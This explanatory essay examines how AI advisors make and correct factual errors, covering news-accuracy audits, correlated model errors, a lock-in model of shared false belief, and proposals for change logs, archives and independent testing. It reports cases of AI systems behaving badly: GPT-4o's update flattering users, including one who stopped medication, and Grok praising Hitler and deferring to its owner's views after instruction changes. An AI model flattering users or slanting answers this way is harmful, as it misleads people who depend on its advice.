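A language model first learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. Its developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers, a stage called *post-training*. The developer also writes instructions, called a *system prompt*, that the model receives before each conversation. Many AI advisors also search the web while answering. Errors can enter at any of these stages.

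The largest international test of AI assistants' answers to news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing, and whether they separated fact from opinion.

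They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. This figure includes sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies, so it is not an error rate, though it is often quoted as one. Sourcing problems, including missing links and links that did not support the claim, were the most common and appeared in 31 percent of answers. Twenty percent had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 37 percent for Copilot, 36 percent for ChatGPT and 30 percent for Perplexity. Nearly all of that gap came from sourcing.

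The rate of significant problems varied widely with the kind of question. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found such problems in 47 percent of answers about how many people had died in the recent Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

The broadcasters had a stake in the results, since they compete with AI companies for audiences and want more control over how those companies use their work. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' journalism where possible, which created more chances for sourcing errors. But they reported an improvement that weakened their case. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in its first test, published in February 2025, to 37 percent in the second.

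The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures. Other organisations have tested newer models, with very different results.

The harshest assessment comes from Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions and published the results in May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and for Grok the figure was nearly 52 percent. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so these figures also reflect the grader's mistakes.

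A test by NPR and the rating company NewsGuard, described in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026), was more encouraging. They used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia to write questions for chatbots and search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The comparison with search engines makes this test more useful than the others, because somebody who stops using a chatbot will probably use a search engine, and search engines also mislead people.

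For ten weeks from mid-July 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 ordinary questions every day. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* calls the results mixed. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods surrounding the more sensitive political questions. But the chatbots sometimes gave old information as current. *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, an account of the results by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, says that on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

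One of Gemini's errors was harder to spot because a reader would need the daily figures to notice it. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August and answered 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the people who arrived on 1 August.

Users can also introduce errors. In late 2025 the consumer group Which? asked several AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a tax-free British savings account. The real limit is £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the mistake. Across all the questions, TechRound reports scores of 70 percent for Google's AI Overviews, 64 percent for ChatGPT and 55 percent for Meta AI, which came last. Which? also found that Copilot wrongly advised that any cancelled or delayed flight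 qualifies for a full refund.

These results cannot be averaged into one error rate, because each organisation chose its own questions and defined errors differently. They show that answers are least reliable where facts have changed recently or rules have exceptions. Answers also vary from one attempt to the next. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about British public services and found extremely high variance in all of them, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

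### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Users can sometimes catch a chatbot's mistake by comparing its answer with another chatbot's, but this doesn't work when both make the same mistake. In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked several models about images and claims circulating online. When shown a fake picture of a political rally in Wigan, Grok described it as real, ChatGPT as a car boot sale, and a Gemini model as the back of a bus. Anyone who asked two of them would have known that something was wrong. But when Full Fact asked about a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane, Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all described it as real.

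*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes on standard tests. In one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, asking a second one therefore becomes less likely to expose the mistakes that remain.

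The models also give similar answers to open-ended questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and found that most replies compared it to a river or a weaver. The same tendency could narrow the facts and arguments people come across, which would do more harm than a shortage of metaphors.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested this with 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, broke the answers into about 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They used these groups to calculate the effective number of distinct claims. A model that makes ten claims equally often scores 10, while a model that spends 91 percent of its output on one claim and 1 percent on each of the other nine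 scores about 1.6.

Diversity rose over time in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen. The largest single gains came with Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which contradicts the common prediction that models will keep narrowing. But every model was less diverse than the top 40 Google results for the same topics, collected on 1 January 2026. GPT-5 did best, averaging 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the search results. Letting a model draw on web pages raised its score. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones.

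Those scores do not measure accuracy or show how much one model's claims differ from another's, and a model could raise its score by making up more falsehoods. They are better evidence of which knowledge gets left out. For five of the eight countries compared, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia's account of local people and events significantly more than they matched the account in the country's own language.

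Post-training probably causes much of the narrowing. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared the solutions to climate change that models gave before and after this stage, tracking which of 48 topics became more or less prominent. They found that a model trained specially on climate questions helped preserve a broader range. Some narrowing is welcome, because post-training is also meant to remove false and abusive answers.

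### How a model and its users could mislead each other

AI companies train new models partly on what people write, and earlier models' answers partly shape what people believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) explains how this loop could entrench a false belief.

In one model, an AI advisor and its users all try to estimate the same number. The users keep taking their own slightly inaccurate measurements. In every round, the AI combines all the users' beliefs and announces the result, and each user combines that result with their own measurements. The users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI learns from their inflated confidence, and the next round inflates it further.

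Whether this escalates depends on two trust weights. The first, λ₁, is the share of each user's stated confidence that the AI accepts, and the second, λ₂, is the share of the AI's stated confidence that each user accepts. A weight of 1 means accepting the other side's stated confidence in full. If there are N participants, one of them the AI, there are N − 1 users. When every user gains one unit of confidence, the AI gains (N − 1) × λ₁ units, and each user gets back (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. With 100 users, small differences in trust determine whether confidence escalates or fades.

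| Trust weights | One unit of confidence comes back as | After ten round trips |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.09 | 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81 | 0.12 |
| One 0.09, the other 0.11 | 100 × 0.09 × 0.11 = 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Both 0.11 | 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21 | 6.7 |

If the product is below 1, the echo fades and the users' measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the measurements soon have almost no influence and everyone becomes certain of whatever seemed true in the early rounds. This can happen even if neither side is gullible, since a weight of 0.11 means ignoring 89 percent of the other side's stated confidence.

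The proof shows only that the final belief will not be exactly right. If the users' measurement errors are independent, as the model assumes, the final error would usually be small because most of the individual errors cancel out. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the final answer would typically miss the truth by only a few percent of one user's usual error. A serious mistake would be locked in only if something, such as a popular website with a wrong figure, pushed many users in the same direction at the start.

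The other assumptions may fail too. Qiu and colleagues concede that people trust each individual less as a group grows. If the AI divides a fixed amount of trust among all its users, so that λ₁ equals 1/(N − 1), the product equals λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the AI more than themselves. Real models also learn from sources other than their users' beliefs, such as textbooks and math problems with checkable answers, and some users check facts elsewhere.

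The team also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model playing users and another copy playing the authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether a falling population would be good for young people. In every simulation, the users drifted to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale of opinion from 0 to 1. This shows such a loop can produce extreme agreement. But the researchers told the simulated users how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence that could have changed their minds.

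For evidence about real people, the team used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. This diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. On the team's main measure, the trend turned downward at all three model version changes they could test. Among the most active users, tracked individually, all six measures showed a loss of diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

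Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. People may have started using each new version for different tasks. Messages can also become less varied without anyone coming to believe something false, so nobody has yet observed the lock-in that the model describes.

### OpenAI's flattering update

Some of the best-documented corrections concern a chatbot's behavior rather than a factual error. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. In one widely shared screenshot, the model praised a user who said they had stopped taking their medication.

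Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests, which included none for flattery, looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it on the basis of these results, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users noticed within days and posted examples online. On 27 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that recent updates had made the model too "sycophant-y and annoying". That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore corrected the error in less than a week, even counting from the testers' warnings shortly before the release.

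OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a much fuller one on 2 May. In the second, it said it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened the existing signal that had been limiting flattery. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, and to announce even small updates. It had not announced this one properly because it expected users to notice little difference.

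OpenAI did correct its own error, and it admitted the problem publicly and gave a plausible cause. But outsiders had to take much of its account on trust, because it did not release the withdrawn model or the results of its trial. Neither post described any attempt to contact people who had received bad advice or to mark the flattering answers in their chat histories. Somebody who had asked about leaving a job or stopping a treatment that weekend would have learned of the problem only from the news. ChatGPT conversations are also private, so nobody outside the company could count the people the model had misled.

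### Grok's instructions

Changing a system prompt takes minutes, so it is a quick way to correct a model or to bias it. In February 2025, users got xAI's Grok to reveal a system prompt instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, the company's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

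On 14 May Grok began telling users of X, Musk's social network, about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions on the morning of the 14th. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, require review of every change and monitor the answers around the clock. It never said who had made the change or why.

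In early July xAI added a line to Grok's published prompts telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then deleted the line, and anyone could see the change because the prompts were public. But on 12 July xAI blamed other instructions, which it said an update had brought back from old code. These had told Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. xAI apologised and said the update had been active for 16 hours. The episode shows that publishing one set of instructions does not reveal everything that steers a model.

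Grok had posted these answers in public, so journalists could save them before xAI deleted many of them. The deletions kept other people from reading those answers but did not correct the errors for people who had already read them.

That month users also found that the newest version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model had looked for the company's views because it had none of its own, and changed the instructions again. The searching may have been accidental, but a *New York Times* analysis described a deliberate change to Grok's answers. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok named low birth rates instead. Someone who asked only afterwards could not have told this change from the correction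 of a mistake.

### Errors that nobody announces

AI companies make no public statement about most wrong answers. A user can click thumbs down, but the company does not normally tell them what it changed. Full Fact's trial gives rare evidence of what happens to ordinary factual errors, because the charity asked the models about each claim just before publishing an article on it and again afterwards.

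In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors. That count can't be turned into an error rate, because Full Fact does not say how many answers it checked and it chose claims that were already misleading people. After the articles came out, every model that had been fooled by the Ryanair picture got it right. With a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model corrected themselves using Full Fact's article, but two other Gemini models still gave incorrect information.

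In these cases the correction came from the open web. The developer did not have to investigate or admit anything, because a model that searches can find a new article and change its answer. This can be very fast, but somebody else has to pay for the fact check, and the model has to find it and rely on it rather than on the pages that spread the false claim. One Gemini model supported a false statement about King Charles with links to fake news articles of the kind Full Fact often debunks.

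OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through an interface for software developers rather than the versions most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, so the results cannot show what answers people would have got from the website earlier. X did not reply.

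A corrected answer can also contain a new mistake. When asked whether Starmer had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from Britain, Grok correctly answered no but attributed a made-up quotation to Mamdani. After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the quotation but wrongly said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

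## What the history can and cannot teach about AI advisors

AI advisors have existed for only a few years, too short a time to show how well they would correct their mistakes over decades. Several writers have therefore looked to older authorities. Harari, for example, drew on the history of churches and dictatorships to argue that AI needs strong self-correcting mechanisms.

### Comparisons with older authorities

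Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *Will Power Return to the Clouds?*, compare the Galileo affair with the way technology firms moderate content. They examine how each authority punishes people, how it claims legitimacy, whose knowledge it draws on, whether people trust it or merely rely on it, and how people resist. They conclude that both the Church and the firms let a few people make decisions, justify those decisions by a standard that ordinary people can't easily dispute, and exclude many people. Latin once kept most Europeans out of learned debate, and they think training data written mostly in English has a similar effect today. The main differences they see are that the firms act faster, reach the whole world, and have many users who rely on their systems without trusting them.

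They make four proposals. A public international register would record each version of an AI model and of the rules that filter its output. At least 30 percent of the seats on AI standards committees would go to people from the global South, indigenous communities and linguistic minorities. Schools and public campaigns would teach people how these systems work and how to appeal against their decisions. Communities would control and license their own texts through "data trusts".

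Two cases cannot show which features of an authority make its errors last. Neither authority corrected itself quickly, and Torkestani and Mansouri do not measure how long any correction took, so the history does not test their proposals. Moderating content also differs from giving advice, since a moderator removes what somebody else wrote. Torkestani and Mansouri contrast today's hidden moderation with public heresy trials, but the Roman Inquisition also worked largely in secret, and the publicity it gave to Galileo's sentence was exceptional.

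*Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a different comparison, to the Ottoman authorities' long resistance to the printing press, which it attributes partly to fear of errors in printed Qurans. It asks whether government-backed chatbots will concentrate the power to interpret Islam or open-source ones will spread it. This is a more useful question than whether AI resembles a church, because the same technology can support either arrangement, as radio did when Britain gave it to one corporation and the United States licensed hundreds of stations.

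*Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, compares chatbots with the search engines they are replacing. A search engine returns a list of sources and leaves users to compare them, while a chatbot combines the sources into one answer. The paper calls this change "epistemic centralization".

### The case for many people's own inquiry

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the philosopher Philipp Koralus thinks a dominant advisor would be dangerous even if its advice were good. Like Polanyi and Hayek, he starts from science and markets, and he considers such decentralised learning the most robust and general way we have of correcting errors. An advisor should therefore be judged partly by whether it leaves people able to notice that the world has changed.

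His example is a pension scheme that employers enrol staff in by default, with the money invested in index funds, which track the whole stock market. This may suit most people today. But if the economy changes, people who never had to think about their pension will find it hard to notice, and if enough money follows the default, it may itself help change the economy. An AI advisor could set defaults like this in nearly every part of life. Each would depend on a model of how the world works, and people who saw only the options the advisor offered would have few chances to learn that the model was out of date. Soviet biology lost skills in a similar way when universities stopped teaching genetics.

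Koralus wants AI systems to behave more like a good philosophy tutor. Such a tutor might ask you to imagine looking at your watch at noon. The watch says noon, so you believe it is noon, but the watch has stopped. Do you know the time? Most people say no, and so give up the idea that a justified true belief is always knowledge. They reach that conclusion themselves, even though the tutor asked the question. Koralus thinks an AI system should likewise help people reach judgments that would hold up under the most important questions. Under this proposal, users would own and control their systems, keep their conversations private, and choose among competing products.

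One difficulty is that tutors decide which questions to ask, and Koralus accepts that their own views guide this choice. If most people used the same tutor, they could all miss the same question without ever hearing a false statement, much as American viewers of all three networks in 1965 heard little serious criticism of the Vietnam War. He also concedes that decentralised systems can be closed to new ideas and fail to seek the truth. People also often just want a fact, such as how much they can put in an ISA, and need a correct answer rather than a Socratic dialogue.

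In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) proposes written rules for how AI systems weigh evidence. He favors a "Liberal" constitution made up of procedures. Under it, a system should show its reasons, say where its claims come from, answer challenges, express the right amount of confidence, represent disagreements fairly, and revise its conclusions for good reasons but not under pressure alone. He rejects a "Platonic" constitution, which would impose one standard of correct reasoning and tell the system to ignore who is making an argument. A rule passes his test if nobody who wants a cooperative, self-correcting environment for inquiry could reasonably reject it. Two systems could follow the same rules and still disagree, which would help limit correlated error.

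Loi's rules do not settle how many advisors there should be, since a monopoly could adopt them too. He leaves outside testing and debate to later work, although the history suggests they matter at least as much as the rules. Soviet geneticists, for example, already reasoned well but were not free to act on their conclusions.

### The case for one good advisor

The opposing case starts from what philosophers call the track-record argument, which holds that if an authority is reliably better than you at answering some kind of question, you will be right most often if you adopt its answers and set your own reasons aside. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out this argument and then rejects it.

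Suppose an advisor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 percent of the time, you do so 70 percent of the time, and your mistakes are independent of the advisor's. You will disagree on about 32 questions out of 100, and the advisor will be right on 28 or 29 of them. If you always follow the advisor, you will be right 95 percent of the time. If you follow your own judgment in a randomly chosen half of the disagreements, you will be right 82.5 percent of the time.

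A central advisor could also spend more on checking than its rivals, just as a large news agency could outspend a small one. And it would need to fix an error only once to correct every later answer. Suppose twenty separate tools repeat the same false claim, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of fixing it within a month. On average, two will still be wrong at the end of the month, and there is only a 12 percent chance that all twenty will be right. When OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, it changed later answers for everybody, whereas a journal's retraction often reaches few of the people who cite the paper.

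The best model for such an advisor is probably a good statistical office. It would choose its methods on professional grounds, publish them, mark its revisions and compare its answers with records that others had collected. The law would protect its leaders from the government and the company's owners.

Statistical offices measure a few things that other people can also measure, while an AI advisor answers questions about almost everything. A good track record is a reason to trust an AI advisor only if somebody has measured it on the kind of question you are asking. Under central control, one decision can also spoil every answer. Argentina's statistical institute was respected until the government took over its price index in 2007, and repairing the damage took about nine years.

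Lange proposes a middle course, in which users give a reliable system's answer great weight without discarding their own reasons. They should hold back if the question falls outside the area where the system has proved reliable, if it has shown bias or recurring errors, if an equally reliable authority disagrees, or if they know something it has probably not considered. This is sensible advice for a doctor using a program that reads X-rays, but it is harder to follow with a general chatbot, which may answer just as fluently on subjects where nobody has tested it.

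The historical case for a central advisor is strongest on questions like what the inflation rate is, where outsiders can measure the answer and publish what they find. It is much weaker on questions like whether appeasement would satisfy Hitler, which the BBC's editors could not settle in 1938. On such questions people need to hear the arguments on each side, and a single advisor that left some of them out would do more harm than it would on a question outsiders can check.

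### Whether early trust lasts

A single advisor might also become dominant without being good. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of building tools that help people find the truth. Anyone with enough computing power could then build a strong tool quickly, and getting people to trust the right one would be harder.

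Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) names "trust lock-in" as one of the main dangers. People adopt tools they trust and trust tools that many others use, so a mediocre early tool could keep its users after better ones appear. This is more likely if its maker profits from having the tool praise itself and disparage its rivals. Somebody with a political agenda could also build a tool that only looks neutral. Forethought does not advise careful developers to hold back, since some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway.

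This is a prediction, and the historical evidence is mixed. Families kept buying the *Britannica* while hundreds of its articles were half a century old. But Argentines soon stopped believing their official inflation rate, because they saw the real prices every week. Undeserved trust probably lasts longest when users cannot see the errors for themselves. Changing chatbots is also much easier than replacing a set of encyclopedias was, though the gap may narrow as chatbots store more about each user.

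Forethought similarly distinguishes tools that forecast events, which build up a record anyone can check, from tools that clarify difficult concepts, which do not. A clarification can feel satisfying without being right, and training a system on people's approval may make it more persuasive instead of more accurate.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, ask what would make trust in such systems deserved. They work for Google, which sells one of the leading AI advisors. They set three conditions:

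- *Competence* includes keeping related facts consistent. A system that learns there is a new pope should also update what it says about the Church's views.
- *Falsifiability* means that the system sets out its evidence and says what would show its conclusion to be wrong.
- *Epistemic virtue* includes being truthful, admitting the limits of its knowledge, and revising its answers when the evidence changes.

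Lysenko would have failed the second condition, because he replaced his methods before anyone could finish testing them. An AI system might only appear to meet it. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's account of its reasoning may sound plausible without matching how it reached the answer. They also cite research suggesting that the mere presence of an explanation can make people trust a system too much. Their paper proposes the conditions but does not test whether a system that met them would correct its errors sooner.

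### What outsiders can test

Researchers can change the author's name on a text and see whether an AI advisor judges it differently, but historians cannot rerun Galileo's trial that way. Loi did something close to this with six AI systems. He gave them short political arguments, attributed each one to different organisations, and collected 2,976 ratings of how strong the arguments were.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national security argument an average score of 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. A civil rights argument scored 0.74 and 0.72, respectively. The model seems to have marked down an argument that did not fit its supposed source, since a simple bias against CODEPINK would have lowered the group's civil rights score too. Loi does not claim to have isolated the cause.

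Outsiders can also repeat a question often enough to find rare errors. If an advisor gives a particular false answer once in every 1,000 attempts, a person who asks once will almost certainly not see it. Testers who ask 3,000 times have about a 95 percent chance of seeing it. But someone still has to do the research needed to think of the question and know the right answer.

Old versions of a model are also useful, because anyone who has kept a copy can run it today to see what answers it would have given two years ago. Historians have to infer from letters and minutes what a dead official would have said. The copy may not reproduce the original answers exactly, because those also depended on the system prompt, the web pages the model found and some randomness.

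### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI advisor answers in private, whereas the false report of an armistice in 1918 ran on front pages, and rival papers could attack it. If a chatbot gives 10,000 people the same wrong advice about flight refunds, each sees only their own conversation. Koralus thinks personalised answers make this worse. If my advisor warns me about sugar and yours does not, we have no shared experience to complain about.

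An AI advisor also changes without a public edition that readers can compare with the last one. Rome said nothing when it dropped its general ban on Copernican books in 1758, but anyone with two editions of the Index could find the change. Torkestani and Mansouri point out that a technology firm can change its filters for billions of people overnight, and users may learn of it only from the effects.

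In 1937 Soviet statisticians chose to report a census result that Stalin would hate. Few employees of AI companies are in a position to make such a choice. No employee reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so nobody can refuse to release it. Staff can object to a new model or instruction, but one person's change to Grok's instructions altered its answers to many users. Mehdizadeh and colleagues ask who is responsible for the claims such systems generate.

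Finally, an AI advisor may supply the evidence that people use to check it. Marchal and colleagues imagine an AI system that finds a fictional story about a company's collapse on social media and reports it as news. Other systems repeat the report, and soon several sources that seem independent agree. Researchers can run into a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 4 asked the questions and judged the results in the 26 trial runs that gave Loi the idea for his experiment, and in 15 of them it was also the model being tested. He used those runs only for ideas and designed a separate test.

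### Change logs and archived versions

A dated public log of changes to an AI advisor's model, instructions and filters would be the equivalent of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' visible revisions. Torkestani and Mansouri would put such logs in their international register, along with the results of independent tests. Marchal and colleagues suggest public logs of significant updates. xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025. After releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, OpenAI promised to announce even small updates.

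The main objection is that users cannot tell from a log of technical changes which answers have changed. Grok's published prompts did not include the old instructions that helped produce its praise of Hitler. A developer could instead ask the model the same few thousand questions before and after each update and publish both sets of answers. This would be closer to what the bureau does, although the developer would be tempted to tune the model to those questions.

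Archived versions would let outsiders check the log. When the Soviet encyclopedia replaced its article on Beria with one on the Bering Sea, libraries abroad kept both sets of pages. Anyone can already keep old versions of open-weight models, which developers publish as downloadable files. Companies that keep their models private decide what to preserve. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to let outsiders use them.

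Forethought suggests that researchers could also use models whose knowledge stops at a known date to test forecasting methods, by asking the models to forecast events that have since happened. The objection to open archives is that an old model may have dangerous faults that its developer has since fixed, and anybody who can run it can exploit them. Giving access only to approved researchers would reduce this risk, but somebody would have to choose them.

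### Error rates and outside testers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes the uncertainty of its jobs figures and checks the figures against insurance records. AI developers publish some accuracy figures, but they choose the tests themselves. Marchal and colleagues want the public to help decide how much error is acceptable before a system works unsupervised in fields such as medicine and law.

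Most questions have no equivalent of the insurance records, so experts would have to check a random sample of answers. They would need roughly 1,800 answers to measure an error rate of about 5 percent to within one percentage point. At 15 minutes each, this would take about 450 hours for one subject and one version of one model. A fair sample would also have to come from real conversations, which are private. A single error rate for all subjects would take less work to measure, but a patient could learn little from it about the accuracy of answers on drug doses.

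A company should not be the only one to measure its own errors. Lysenko's critics could test his seed treatment, but they could not inspect his farm while Khrushchev protected him. Outside testers therefore need access that the company cannot withdraw after a bad report. Testing the ordinary product would also avoid the objection that OpenAI and Google made to Full Fact's results.

Forethought suggests that organisations with less money but better incentives should concentrate on testing AI tools publicly, which could cost less than building them. But testers can also be captured, and may soften their reports if they depend on a company for money or future contracts. They would need independent funding and the right to publish, as well as access, so that the public does not have to rely on a leak to learn of their criticism, as it did at the BBC.

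### Correction notices and rival providers

News agencies send corrections to everyone who received the mistake. A chatbot's developer could do the same by adding a notice to old conversations that contained a serious error. Marchal and colleagues propose retracting outputs that are demonstrably false. OpenAI did not mention any such measure in its explanations of the update that made its chatbot flatter users.

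To send such notices, a company would have to search private conversations and decide which answers were wrong enough to matter. It might also fear that admitting an error would help somebody sue, as Trump did after the BBC apologized. If it sent too many notices, people would stop reading them. Koralus makes this complaint about generic warnings, which he compares to cookie banners on European websites. A company could start with errors about medicines, money and legal deadlines, where a late correction can still prevent harm.

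People can turn to rival providers when a company will not correct itself. Galileo found publishers abroad, and newspapers that the AP shut out could buy news from the United Press. Koralus proposes a marketplace in which users choose both their AI systems and the sets of questions that guide them. The main objection is that different models often make the same mistakes.

Competition could also reward the wrong advisors. Ozzie Gooen's *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (2025), which he labels speculative fiction, asks whether AI systems that defend people's false beliefs might outmatch those that offer better ones. The worry is plausible, since people liked OpenAI's flattering model in its first trial. Competing advisors are most useful if some use different sources and methods and independent tests show users which are more accurate.
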